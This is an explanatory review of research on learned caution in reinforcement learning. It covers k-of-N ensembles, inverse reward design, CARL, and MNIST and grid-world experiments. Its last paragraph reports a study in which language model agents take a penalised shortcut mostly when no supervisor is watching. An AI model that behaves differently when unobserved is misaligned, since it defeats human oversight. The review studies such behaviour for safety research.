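Random draws also limit the influence of a rare warning. If 5% of the networks predict disaster, a draw of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%. With k = 1, one such network is enough to determine the update, but when the draw includes none, the warning has no effect on the agent's plan in that round.

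### Tasks with no fixed end

For a picture, the value of an action is just its predicted reward. For a car, the value of braking also depends on what happens afterwards. The algorithm therefore keeps separate regret totals for every state, and replaces the reward of an action with the return from taking it once and following the current policy from then on. If $q_s(a,\pi;r)$ is that return in state s under reward function r, and $v_s(\pi;r)$ is the return from following the policy throughout, the regret, or *advantage*, of the action is

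$$\rho_s(a,\pi;r) = q_s(a,\pi;r) - v_s(\pi;r)$$

Counterfactual regret minimisation comes from research on large games with hidden information, such as poker. In its original form, it keeps totals for every possible history of play. Chen and Bowling showed that when only the rewards are uncertain, it needs totals only for each combination of state and time step. This version still requires a last time step, which a drive in *Learning to Be Cautious* doesn't have. The theoretical contribution of Mohammedalamen and colleagues is a proof that the method needs totals only for each state, regardless of the time step.

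The proof rests on a known result called the *performance difference lemma*. For any two policies π and π′,

$$v_s(\pi';r) - v_s(\pi;r) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_S(A,\pi;r)\right]$$

Here S is a state drawn according to how often π′ visits it, with later visits discounted, and A is the action π′ chooses there. The gap between the two policies is the sum of one-step gaps, each comparing one choice by π′ with what π would have done in the same state.

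For example, suppose there is only one state, π always takes an action that earns 0, π′ always takes one that earns 1, and γ = 0.9. The policies' returns are 0 and 1. Switching to the better action for a single step adds 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Dividing by 1 − γ scales this up to the full difference of 1.

The lemma allows the algorithm to treat each state separately. If no action in any state has a large total advantage over the policies the agent used, then no complete policy can have one either. Suppose that regret matching keeps the total advantage of every action in every state at or below $C_T$ after T rounds. Then, for any fixed policy π,

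$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ v_{r_t}(\pi) - v_{r_t}(\pi_t) \right] \le \frac{C_T}{1-\gamma}, \qquad C_T = 2U\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,T}$$

U is the largest absolute value of a reward, and |𝒜| is the number of actions. The left-hand side is the total amount by which π would have outperformed the algorithm's own policies. It grows only with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round (the total divided by T) shrinks towards zero as T grows.

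The final theorem adds the effect of drawing networks at random. With probability at least 1 − p, the best policy in the sequence comes within $\varepsilon_T$ of the k-of-N robust optimum. With the value of $C_T$ given above, this margin is

$$\varepsilon_T = \frac{2U}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{T}} + 4U\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/p)}{T}}$$

The first term is the average shortfall from learning, and the second allows for an unlucky series of draws. The theorem also covers a policy picked at random from the sequence, since the user may not know which one is best. With probability at least (1 − p)(1 − q), that policy comes within $\varepsilon_T/q$ of the optimum. For example, if q = 0.5 and p is small, it has at least a nearly even chance of being within $2\varepsilon_T$ of the optimum.

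This guarantees that the method eventually works, but it is of little use for runs of the length in the experiments. In the picture task there are 11 actions, γ is 0 and U is 1. After 100 rounds, with p = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 1.64. Rewards in that task lie between 0 and 1, so every policy is already within that margin of the optimum. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 27,000 rounds, or 540,000 networks if each round drew 20 new ones. In the driving task, with five actions and γ = 0.99, the first term alone would take about 20 million rounds to fall to a tenth of U.

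Such bounds are usually very pessimistic. In the experiments, the value of the policies levelled off quickly and varied little between runs, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues concluded that more rounds would change little. They used the last policy of each run, which the theorem doesn't directly cover. Chen and Bowling's version of the guarantee also requires stopping at a random round, but they followed earlier researchers in assuming that stopping at a convenient time is random enough.

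More importantly, the theorem defines success by the ensemble's own predictions. If the networks are wrong in the same way, a policy can be optimal by that standard and still be dangerous. The evidence on unreliable uncertainty estimates is relevant to this problem.

### Assumptions and cost

The restriction to uncertain rewards, with known transitions, matters because uncertainty about transitions changes what a good policy depends on. An agent that receives no rewards while acting learns nothing about them from its past, so it can choose its action from the current state alone. But an agent driving a car that has just skidded has learned something about the car's grip, so a good policy would depend on the history as well as the current state.

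The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of decisions. In Chen and Bowling's diabetes problem, with nine states, three actions and three decisions, a policy that ignores history needs 27 entries, one for each state and time step, while one that uses history needs 6,813. With ten decisions, the numbers would be 90 and about 70 trillion. Using history was feasible for Chen and Bowling's treatments with two or three stages, but it is infeasible for a drive.

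Mohammedalamen and colleagues also store the policy as a table, with separate entries for every state, and calculate its exact value under each sampled reward model in every round. Both are feasible in a small grid. A car with a camera rarely receives the same image twice, so it would need a policy that generalises across states and an approximate way to find the worst models. Other researchers have combined counterfactual regret minimisation with such approximations, but the theorem does not cover them.

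Training the ensemble takes most of the computing time. A run of 100 rounds with N = 20 uses 2,000 networks, each once. Training them took about 50 GPU hours for each image experiment and about 300 for all the image experiments together. The driving networks took about 25 minutes each on an ordinary processor, or 833 hours in total, whereas 100 rounds of planning took about three minutes. That is modest for a research project with tiny networks, but training 2,000 copies of a large modern model would be prohibitive. As an alternative, Mohammedalamen and colleagues mention networks designed to represent many possible models at once.

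Planning could be even faster. Since the transitions are known, a program can calculate once how often the current policy visits each state, then score any number of reward models by summing their predictions, weighted by those frequencies.

### Doubting the written reward

An agent can also be unsure whether its designers gave it the right reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers usually check that the reward leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the agent should trust it in those situations and be less sure of it elsewhere. A conference summary of the paper uses the example of a car that drives too fast on snowy roads.

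If r* is the reward the designer really wants, r̂ is the one the designer wrote, and M is the training environment, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r^* \mid \hat r, M) \;\propto\; P(\hat r \mid r^*, M)\,P(r^*)$$

The important term is $P(\hat r \mid r^*, M)$, the probability that a designer with goal $r^*$ would have written $\hat r$ for environment $M$. It is high when $\hat r$ would lead to behaviour in $M$ that is good according to $r^*$.

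Suppose the designer rewards a car for distance and penalises collisions, and the training roads include roadworks but no snow. If the designer had wanted the car to avoid roadworks, this reward would have produced visibly bad driving in training, so the agent can infer that driving through roadworks is probably acceptable. It can infer nothing about snow, because a designer who thinks driving fast on snow is terrible could have written the same reward as one who doesn't mind it. Both would have seen the same driving in training. The agent should therefore take both possibilities seriously when it first encounters snow.

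The agent then needs a risk-averse way to act on its uncertainty about the reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, lists several, including maximising the worst-case reward, either state by state or over a whole trajectory, and comparing each state with a reference point. The choice affects how cautious the agent is, just as k and N do.

An agent can also subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward it infers. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that infers rewards from demonstrations in a small grid where only one tile's reward is unknown. When the agent plans for the average inferred reward, it cuts across the unknown tile, because the estimated value of that route is 8.0 and the value of going around is 5.2. When it plans for the average minus two standard deviations,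 the value of the shortcut drops to 2.7 and it takes the detour.

Unlike k-of-N, this measure can lower an action's score when a model's prediction for that action improves. In the worked example, if Model 1's prediction for action A rose from 0.9 to 9, the standard deviation would grow so much that A's score would fall from about −0.4 to −5.4. The change would not affect a 1-of-4 agent, because Model 1 isn't the pessimistic model.

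Inverse reward design and learned caution start with different information. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work, the agent has a formula that assigns a reward to driving on snow, but is uncertain whether the designer meant it to apply there. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' work, the agent treats its training rewards as correct but is uncertain how they extend to snow. If the designers made a mistake in the rewards for dry roads, for example by rewarding speed too much, the second agent's networks would all learn the mistake, so comparing their predictions would not reveal it. Inverse reward design might not catch the mistake either, since it assumes that the reward works reasonably well in the setting it was written for.

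Later researchers have reduced the designer's work and changed the assumptions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the agent combines these rewards as evidence about one underlying goal. This helps with snow if one of the environments is snowy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers all the true rewards that have a given correlation with the written one over a reference policy's behaviour, and optimises for the worst case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly distinguishes the true reward, which is too complex to write out exactly, from the proxy that the agent optimises instead.

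### Doubting how the world moves

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) focuses on uncertainty about how the world responds to the agent's actions, which the methods above leave out. The paper compares its agent, CARL, to a driver in a rental car, who goes slowly and takes wide turns until the steering and brakes feel familiar. CARL first practises in a variety of simulated environments where accidents do no harm, then has to adapt to a new environment where they do.

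During practice, CARL trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state from the current state and action. The practice environments differ in some hidden respect, such as the width of the car, and the agent never learns which one it is in, so the predictions spread out to cover the different ways the world might respond. To choose an action in the new environment, CARL simulates many possible outcomes for each candidate sequence of actions, scores each sequence, takes the first action of the highest-scoring one, and then plans again.

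Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of caution. The reward-based version scores a sequence by the lower half of its predicted rewards, which is close to a CVaR. The other version also learns to predict catastrophic states, such as touching the edge of the road, and scores an action sequence A as

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A)$$

where R(A) is its average predicted reward, g(A) adds up the predicted probabilities of catastrophe along the way, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This version needs someone to label the catastrophic states during practice.

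The labels mattered. In the driving task, CARL practised turning a corner with cars between 0.05 and 0.1 wide. When the car was 0.2 wide, the version with labels was the only method that made the turn. It drove more slowly and took the corner wider, and sometimes it swung out, backed up and then finished the turn. In a running task with a simulated robot whose front foot was disabled, the version with labels scored around 1,400, an agent that adapted without caution scored nearly 1,200, and the reward-based version scored only 750. With a robotic hand that had to rotate two balls, the reward-based version dropped them more often than the agent without caution.

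Caution helped little when the new environment resembled the old ones, and the version with labels did slightly worse there in the driving and pole-balancing tasks. Its benefit was also limited when the new environment was very different. With poles much longer than any the agents had practised with, almost every method failed in every episode, although CARL kept the pole up for longer.

The poor results of the reward-based version suggest that pessimism about reward may not produce safe behaviour by itself. They don't refute *Learning to Be Cautious*, because CARL is pessimistic about different predictions. Each of CARL's models also allows for randomness in the next state, so the lower half of the outcomes reflects chance as well as ignorance. But the results suggest that a person's description of what counts as a catastrophe can add something that an agent's reward signal leaves out.

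CARL also keeps learning after it enters the new environment. It needs no reward signal to do this, because it can compare the result of each action with its prediction. A car on snow could learn about its grip this way, but it wouldn't learn how much its designers object to minor damage. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) develops the idea further with an agent that uses recent experience to narrow the range of environments it might be in, and applies a CVaR objective to the range that remains.

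Zhang and colleagues' agent plans again at every step, which avoids the enormous table of histories that an exact solution would require. But this approach loses a guarantee like the one for k-of-N, and the agent has to make its first moves on the snow with models it trained elsewhere.

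## Image tests of learned caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues first tried their algorithm on one-step image tasks. In each task, the agent trains on handwritten digits and then sees pictures of clothing or handwritten letters, for which it has never received a reward. The cautious choice becomes harder to find from task to task. At first, one action always gives the same small reward. Later, the agent has to work out which wrong answers carry the smallest penalty, and finally it has to notice whether help is available.

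### The pictures and the agents

The agents train on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They are then tested on 10,000 new digits, 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 capital and lower-case letters. The letters resemble the training pictures much more closely than the clothing does. For *EMNIST*, Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) took the letters from the same archive as the digits and processed them the same way, so that any program built for the digits could also accept the letters as input.

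The agents differ in how pessimistic they are. The most cautious is 1-of-20, which plans for the worst of 20 sampled networks. The 1-of-10 agent is less cautious, and 5-of-10 is less cautious still. The 10-of-10 agent is risk-neutral because it averages all ten networks. For comparison, an ordinary agent uses a single network and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Its results are averages over all 2,000 networks. Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran each of the other agents ten times, with the networks in a different order each time. The agents see only action numbers and aren't told that one action means "7" and another means "help".

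The main measure is how often an agent takes a cautious action on the clothing and letters. An agent could get a perfect score by asking for help on every picture, so this score means little without the agent's results on new digits, where it should answer.

### All images together or one at a time

Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran each test in two ways. In the all-images regime, the agent ranks the networks by the average reward its policy would earn over the whole collection of images. In the single-image regime, it makes a separate plan for each image and ranks the networks on that image alone.

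In an invented example, there are two networks and two pictures, and the agent is considering labelling a boot "9" and a shirt "3". Asking for help gives a reward of 0.25.

| | "9" on the boot | "3" on the shirt | Average of the two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| Network 2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If the agent ranks the networks on both pictures together, guessing earns 0.45 even under the worst network, so the agent guesses. If it plans for the boot alone, the worst network predicts 0 for "9", so asking for help is better, and the same is true for the shirt. When the pictures are ranked together, a network's low prediction for one is offset by its high prediction for the other. Over 10,000 pictures, most of the disagreement between networks cancels out in this way.

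The all-images regime suits an agent that sorts a large archive of photographs, where a few errors hardly matter. The single-image regime is closer to the car in the snow, because good driving on the next bend doesn't make up for a crash on this one. It is also very pessimistic for an agent that makes thousands of decisions, because the agent prepares for bad luck separately in each one.

The 10-of-10 agent behaves the same in both regimes. It keeps every network it draws, so the ranking has no effect.

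### A help action that always pays

In the basic task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct digit, 0 for a wrong one, and always 0.25 for asking for help. The table shows how often two of the agents asked for help on unfamiliar pictures.

| | Clothing, all images | Clothing, single image | Letters, all images | Letters, single image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | about 2% | about 2% | about 1% | about 1% |
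| 1-of-20 | 29% | 89% | 6% | 68% |

In the single-image regime, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help 46 times as often as the ordinary agent on clothing and 69 times as often on letters. Most of this increase comes from pessimism and little from averaging. The risk-neutral 10-of-10 agent asked for help on about 3% of letters, only slightly more than a single network did.

The results on new digits show whether the cautious agents had learned to ask for help regardless of the image. The table gives the single-image results, where caution is strongest. Its last column shows wrong answers, calculated by subtracting correct answers and requests for help from the total.

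| | Correct | Help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 99.39% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| 5-of-10 | 99.07% | 0.41% | 0.52% |
| 1-of-10 | 97.95% | 1.72% | 0.33% |
| 1-of-20 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% |

The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of clothing but on less than 3% of digits, so it clearly wasn't cautious about everything. It also halved the rate of wrong answers. But out of 10,000 digits, it gave 252 fewer correct answers than 10-of-10 and 29 fewer wrong ones, so roughly nine in ten of its extra requests for help were unnecessary.

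The main text states that the two most cautious agents ask for help on fewer than 2% of familiar pictures, but the appendix table gives 2.83% for the 1-of-20 agent. The error doesn't change the result and probably came from dropping the decimals, since in the first version Mohammedalamen and colleagues gave the two rates as 2% and 1%, where the table has 2.83% and 1.72%.

### Letters that look like digits

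The 68% for letters hides large differences. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also show how often 1-of-20 chose each action for each letter, in figures rounded to the nearest tenth:

| Letter | Most common digit | Share of that digit | Share of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| S | 5 | 80% | 10% |
| I | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| L | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Z | 2 | 70% | 30% |

On the other 21 letters, the agent asked for help about 79% of the time on average.

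The paper contradicts itself about letters that resemble digits. The main text says that 1-of-20 tends not to ask for help on o, s, i, l, j and z, but a passage in the appendix says that the agent is *more* likely to ask for help on these letters because it recognises that the picture is ambiguous. The figures support the main text for every letter except j, where the agent asked for help about 90% of the time.

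When shown an O, the agent names "0" however its designers set k and N. It has seen thousands of round shapes, and "0" earned a reward of 1 for nearly all of them, so all its networks predict about 1 for "0" on an O, and the agent has no disagreement to plan around. The mistaken explanation is appealing because a careful person who knew about letters would see that a round shape could be an O or a zero, and might ask which, but the agent doesn't know that letters exist.

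In the first version, Mohammedalamen and colleagues called it reasonable to confuse these letters with digits. Judging from the picture alone, it is, because many handwritten Os are identical to zeros and no agent could tell them apart without further information. But the agent has no more evidence about the reward for a letter O than about the reward for a boot. It can detect the missing evidence for the boot because its networks disagree, but they agree about the O. The most cautious agent in the experiment would therefore answer "0" to the letter every time, even if doing so caused serious harm.

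The results on lookalike letters are therefore more informative than the successes on clothing. A boot is an easy test because it looks unfamiliar. New inputs are more dangerous when they resemble something the agent knows.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is general. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane happens to have one of those features, the network may confidently classify it as a cat, even though it looks nothing like one. They find that representing epistemic uncertainty, as an ensemble does, does not remove the problem.

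Ensembles are still useful. The usual test of epistemic uncertainty measures how often a method gives a random unfamiliar picture a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. *probly* (2026) reports such a test on a large collection of photographs, in which an ensemble clearly outperformed a single network. This is compatible with Li and Lu's argument, since a method can rank most pictures correctly and still give low uncertainty scores to some that should have high ones.

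Training on letters would help with some of these cases, but not all. In *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025), a simple network trained on labelled letters still misread I as L 187 times and L as I 221 times, more than for any other pair. Both letters are mostly a vertical stroke, and the marks that distinguish them cover few pixels.

### Cautious answers without a help action

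The next task has no help action, so the agent has to name a digit even when the image shows a boot. Naming the digit *a* gives a reward of *a* + 1 if it is correct and a penalty of (*a* + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Naming "0" can therefore gain 1 or lose about 0.22, while naming "9" can gain 10 or lose about 1.22.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues chose these numbers so that no action is better than another for an agent that is guessing blindly. If all ten digits are equally likely, action a is correct one time in ten, and its average reward is

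$$\frac{1}{10}(a+1) - \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{a+2}{9} = \frac{(a+1)-(a+2)}{10} = -0.1$$

The variable a cancels out, so every action loses 0.1 on average. The actions differ only in how much is at stake, which is least for the low digits. An agent that names low digits for unfamiliar pictures is therefore being cautious.

Blind guessing is a knife-edge, though. Suppose the agent believes that whichever digit it names has probability p of being correct. Moving up by one digit then changes its expected reward by

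$$p - \frac{1-p}{9} = \frac{10p-1}{9}$$

This is positive whenever p is above 0.1. An agent that is even slightly optimistic about its guesses should name the highest digit it can, and an agent that expects to be wrong should name "0". The ordinary agent tends to be optimistic because it takes the highest of ten unreliable predictions. The cautious agent plans for the networks that predict the lowest rewards.

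On clothing, 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 named lower digits on average than the other agents in both regimes, and more cautious agents had lower averages. On letters in the all-images regime, the agents ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute to the similarity between letters and digits. All the agents still named nearly all the familiar digits correctly.

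The letter E, which has no obvious counterpart among the digits, shows the change well. The ordinary agent called it an 8 about 40% of the time and a 9 about 20% of the time. In the single-image regime, 1-of-20 called it a 0 about 40% of the time, and an 8 or a 9 about 10% of the time each. Although an E looks nothing like a 0, the agent chooses 0 because that answer carries the smallest penalty when wrong.

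Methods that detect unfamiliar pictures need an action designated as cautious, and this task doesn't designate one. Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that such methods can't be used here, which is a little too strong, because a designer who did the arithmetic above could designate "0" as the fallback, which would never lose more than 0.22. But the agent received no such instruction and found the low-stakes answers from the rewards for digits alone.

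### Help that is only sometimes available

The hardest of these tasks keeps the same rewards for digits and adds a help action whose value depends on a signal shown with each picture. When the signal is on, asking for help gives a reward of 1/20, which is better than any wrong answer and worse than any correct one. When the signal is off, asking for help always gives a penalty of 11/9, the same as wrongly answering "9".

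A risk-neutral agent has little reason to ask for help even when it can. Naming "9" beats help on average if

$$10p - \frac{11}{9}(1-p) > \frac{1}{20}$$

which is true for any p above about 0.11. In the basic task, a guess had to have at least a 25% chance of being correct.

When help was available, the cautious agents asked for it far more often than the risk-neutral one on both clothing and letters. When it wasn't, they never asked and named low digits instead. So the agents had learned from digits what the help signal meant and applied it correctly to pictures unlike any they had seen. However, they had seen the signal both on and off during training, so the test doesn't show what they would do with an unfamiliar one.

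In the single-image regime with help available, 1-of-20 asked for help with lookalike letters more often than in the basic task, on about 80% of Ss (up from 10%) and about 20% of Os (up from none). The rewards don't readily explain the increase. A correct 5 brings a reward of 6 here, so an agent that assigns a substantial probability to an S being a 5 has more reason to answer 5. The networks for this task were trained separately on different rewards, and their predictions for S presumably varied more. If so, an ensemble's ability to detect a lookalike can depend on training details that have little to do with the lookalike.

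Caution was much more expensive in this task. These are the single-image results on new digits:

| | Correct, help on | Help, help on | Wrong, help on | Wrong, help off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 99.28% | 0.07% | 0.65% | 0.69% |
| 5-of-10 | 98.80% | 0.05% | 1.15% | 0.94% |
| 1-of-10 | 90.68% | 3.25% | 6.07% | 7.82% |
| 1-of-20 | 84.13% | 10.42% | 5.45% | 11.46% |

With help available, 1-of-20 was right on 84.1% of familiar digits, against 99.3% for the risk-neutral agent. Requests for help explain only about two-thirds of the gap. The cautious agent also gave a wrong answer eight times as often, and with the signal off, it was wrong on more than one digit in nine. In the all-images regime the cost was much smaller, with 97.5% correct when help was available. (The paper's tables also list an ordinary agent for this task, but its figures repeat rows from the data-size experiment,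 probably by mistake.)

Caution produces more errors on familiar pictures, which seems odd, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues don't discuss it. One possible reason is that a robust agent hedges. For example, nearly all the networks might read a badly written 4 as a 4, while a few read it as a 9. A risk-neutral agent follows the majority and answers correctly. An agent that plans for the worst network looks for a policy that does well under either reading. If it answers "4" about 66% of the time and "9" about 34% of the time, its average reward is about 2.9 under either reading, whereas asking for help gives only 0.05. This policy is the best by the agent's own standard, but it gets the 4 wrong about a third of the time.

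In the basic task, an even hedge between two digits earns only 0.5 and asking for help earns 0.25. These rewards are much closer together, which may be why caution reduced errors there. If this explanation is right, the k-of-N objective's effect on familiar cases depends on the rewards, so a designer can't assume it will improve safety and would have to measure the effect for each task.

### Whether the caution comes from learning

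An agent might seem cautious because of how its networks are built rather than what they learn. To check this, Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the basic task with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training digits, or 600, 6,000 and 60,000 pictures. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards, so that a network would need many examples to learn that asking for help gives an average reward of 0.25 regardless of the picture.

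Networks trained on smaller sets made more passes through them, from 100 for the largest set to 10,000 for the smallest, so each network processed six million pictures in all. The networks differed in how many distinct pictures they saw.

With 1% of the data, making the agents more robust did not make them cautious. Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that the networks had too little data to learn that help gives a small but steady reward. A network trained on only 600 noisy rewards can fit the noise by tying the value of help to accidental features of the pictures. Its prediction for help on a boot is then as unreliable as its prediction for "7", so a pessimistic agent has no action it can identify as safe.

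The link between robustness and caution returned with 10% of the data and was stronger than with the full set. The table gives single-image results. The shares for letters are averages of the rounded figures for each letter.

| Training digits | 10-of-10, wrong on digits | 1-of-20, wrong on digits | 1-of-20, help on digits | 1-of-20, help on letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.60% | 7.24% | 5.80% | about 25% |
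| 6,000 | 1.21% | 2.14% | 9.08% | about 72% |
| 60,000 | 0.61% | 0.92% | 2.47% | about 67% |

The letters are a partial exception to the result for 1% of the data, since the ordinary agent asked for help on only about 7% of them, compared with 25% for the cautious agent. But 25% is far below what the same method achieved with more data, and the cautious agent made twice as many errors on digits as the risk-neutral one.

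This is good evidence that the agent learns its caution, since the same algorithm with the same settings is cautious or not depending on what it has seen. It doesn't support the simpler claim in the paper's introduction that caution increases with training, because requests for help rose and then fell as the data grew. That makes sense if the networks learn the value of help before they finish learning about digits. An agent with a moderate amount of data would then have learned the value of help but still be uncertain about much else.

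The agent with the least data is the worst case, because it has the most reason to be careful but doesn't yet know which action is the careful one. This makes learned caution a poor way to protect a system early in its training.

### How the value of help changes its use

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tried rewards of 0.1 and 0.5 for help, instead of 0.25. The cautious agents asked for help on unfamiliar pictures less often at 0.1 and almost every time at 0.5, but the order of the agents from most to least cautious stayed the same. In the task with the signal, raising the value of help from 1/50 to 1/5 also made the agents ask more often when help was available.

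On new digits in the single-image regime, the 1-of-20 agent changed as follows:

| Reward for help | Correct | Help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.83% | 0.00% | 1.17% |
| 0.25 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 92.37% | 7.63% | 0.00% |

As help became more valuable, the agent went from 98.8% correct to no recorded errors on the pictures it answered itself, but the share of all pictures it answered correctly fell by more than six points. The appendix's description of accuracy improving is therefore true only of the pictures the agent answered itself.

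When the reward for asking for help was 0.1, caution again raised the error rate above the risk-neutral agent's 0.61%. This is consistent with hedging, because spreading the choice over two or three digits is then worth more than asking. At a reward of 0.5, asking is worth as much as an even hedge between two digits and carries no risk, so the agent asks instead.

The algorithm takes the value of help as given, although that number affects the agent's behaviour about as much as k and N do. Two agents with the same networks and caution settings could behave quite differently if their designers assigned different values to help.

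In these tests, asking for help is only an action with a known reward, and nobody supplies an answer. *ENCP* (2026) shows what an agent can achieve when its requests for help are answered. The agent follows written directions through a simulated building and asks for help whenever the set of actions it can't rule out grows too large. The simulator then takes the correct step for it.

| Share of steps on which the agent asks | Journeys that succeed |
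|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first requests for help are the most useful. Up to a request rate of 6.4%, each extra percentage point of requests raises the success rate by about 0.9 points, but between 32.3% and 68.7% it adds only about 0.2. These figures assume that the helper is always available and never wrong. Each request would be worth less if the helper were sometimes mistaken, and a reward fixed at 0.25 during training would not change to reflect that.

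## Grid-world tests: driving past obstacles and watering unknown plants

Unlike the image tasks, driving requires planning several steps ahead, because a car going fast now may be unable to avoid an obstacle a moment later. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore also tested their agents in a *grid world*, a simulated environment made of square cells.

### The driving test

The world is a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side. The car stays on the bottom row of the picture while the scenery moves down past it. The agent sees two spaces ahead and a speedometer, which ranges from 0 to 3 spaces per step. Obstacles appear at random as new road comes into view, with at most one at a time on each half of the picture.

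The agent can accelerate, brake, cruise, or change lanes to the left or right. Accelerating and braking change the speed by one, starting at the next step. According to the fuller rules in the 2021 version of the paper, a lane change shortens the car's forward movement by one space, and a stopped car can't change lanes.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for each space it moves forward and loses 2 for each off-road space it drives over. When it hits an obstacle, it loses twice its current speed, which is 2 at speed 1 and 6 at speed 3.

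At top speed, the car moves three spaces per step but the agent sees only two, so it can hit an obstacle that was out of view when it chose its action. Even at speed 2, it can't brake in time for an obstacle two spaces ahead, because the car moves two spaces before the brakes take effect, so it has to change lanes instead.

During training, obstacles appear only on the shoulders. The best policy is to stay on the road at full speed, which earns a reward of 3 per step without risk. In the test, obstacles also appear on the road, and the agent has never seen what reward it gets for hitting one there.

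Mohammedalamen and colleagues fixed N at 20 and compared agents with k = 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20, running each five times. The agents that weren't robust drove at full speed almost all the time, as they had in training. The more robust agents drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. The paper plots these trends but doesn't tabulate the values.

### How the penalty carries over to the road

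The training data contain many collisions, all on the shoulder. At least two rules predict every training reward correctly. A reward model can learn that hitting an obstacle is bad anywhere, or only that it is bad on the shoulder. For a collision on the road, a network that learned the general rule predicts a penalty, while one that learned the narrow rule predicts none.

An agent that averages the networks mainly follows what they all learned, which is that driving fast on the road earns a high reward. If the 1-of-20 agent's current policy drives into obstacles, the network that predicts the lowest reward for that policy will tend to be one with the general rule, so the agent learns to avoid obstacles. It also slows down, because the penalty grows with speed.

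This depends on at least some networks extending the penalty to the road, which the design of the test makes easier. The networks receive the picture as four separate layers, for pavement, ditch, car and obstacles, so an obstacle has the same form in the input wherever it is. A network working from camera images would first have to recognise that a tyre on the grass and a tyre on the tarmac are the same kind of thing.

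The agent also has more information than a real car would, because it has the transition probabilities, which include how often obstacles appear on the road.

### Whether slower driving is better

Mohammedalamen and colleagues judge caution in the test world by how the driving looks. Slower driving with fewer collisions looks cautious, but a car that never moved would get the best possible score on all three of their measures.

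A simplified calculation shows how the right speed depends on the hazard. Suppose that hitting an obstacle costs the same on the road as on the shoulder, and that each space of road holds an obstacle with probability p. A car that drives straight ahead at speed v earns v per step and expects vp collisions, each costing 2v. Its average reward per step is

$$v - 2v^2p$$

By this formula, full speed is best when p is below 1/10, speed 2 is best between 1/10 and 1/6, speed 1 is best between 1/6 and 1/2, and the car should stop above 1/2. A real policy would also steer, which favours higher speeds when the agent can see far enough. So even an agent that knew exactly how bad a collision is might reasonably drive fast on a road with few obstacles. The experiment shows that pessimism changes driving in the expected direction, but not whether the most cautious agent slows down too much or too little.

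### Scores that the agent doesn't see

The driving test follows the example of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced eight kinds of small test world, none larger than ten cells by ten. The paper proposed such worlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one, where testing is much harder. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an algorithm can behave safely in a simple world and still be unsafe in a complicated one.

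The test most similar to the driving test is Leike and colleagues' lava world, where an agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. They suggest two ways to survive the change. The agent can look where the lava is and react, or learn a route that stays as far from the lava as possible. The driving agent has a different difficulty because it can see the obstacle but doesn't know that hitting it is bad.

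Leike and colleagues give each world a hidden *performance function* as well as the reward that the agent sees. It scores what the designers actually want. In one world, a box blocks the way to a goal, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the worlds, gives the scores for the two routes:

| Route | Visible reward | Hidden score |
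|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take a detour and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |

An agent that sees only the reward will prefer the corner. The hidden score also depends on whether the agent does its job. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent can score lower by doing nothing than by reaching its goal unsafely. Mohammedalamen and colleagues could have added a similar score, hidden from their agents, to show whether the slow drivers gave up too much progress.

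Another grid world has a supervisor in half of the episodes. The agent loses 30 points of visible reward for taking a shortcut only when the supervisor is present, but the hidden score always subtracts the 30 points. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports one set of results in this world with an average visible reward of 25.8 and an average hidden score of 12.3. The gap of 13.5 means the agent took the shortcut unsupervised in about 45% of all episodes (13.5 ÷ 30), or roughly nine in ten of the unsupervised ones.

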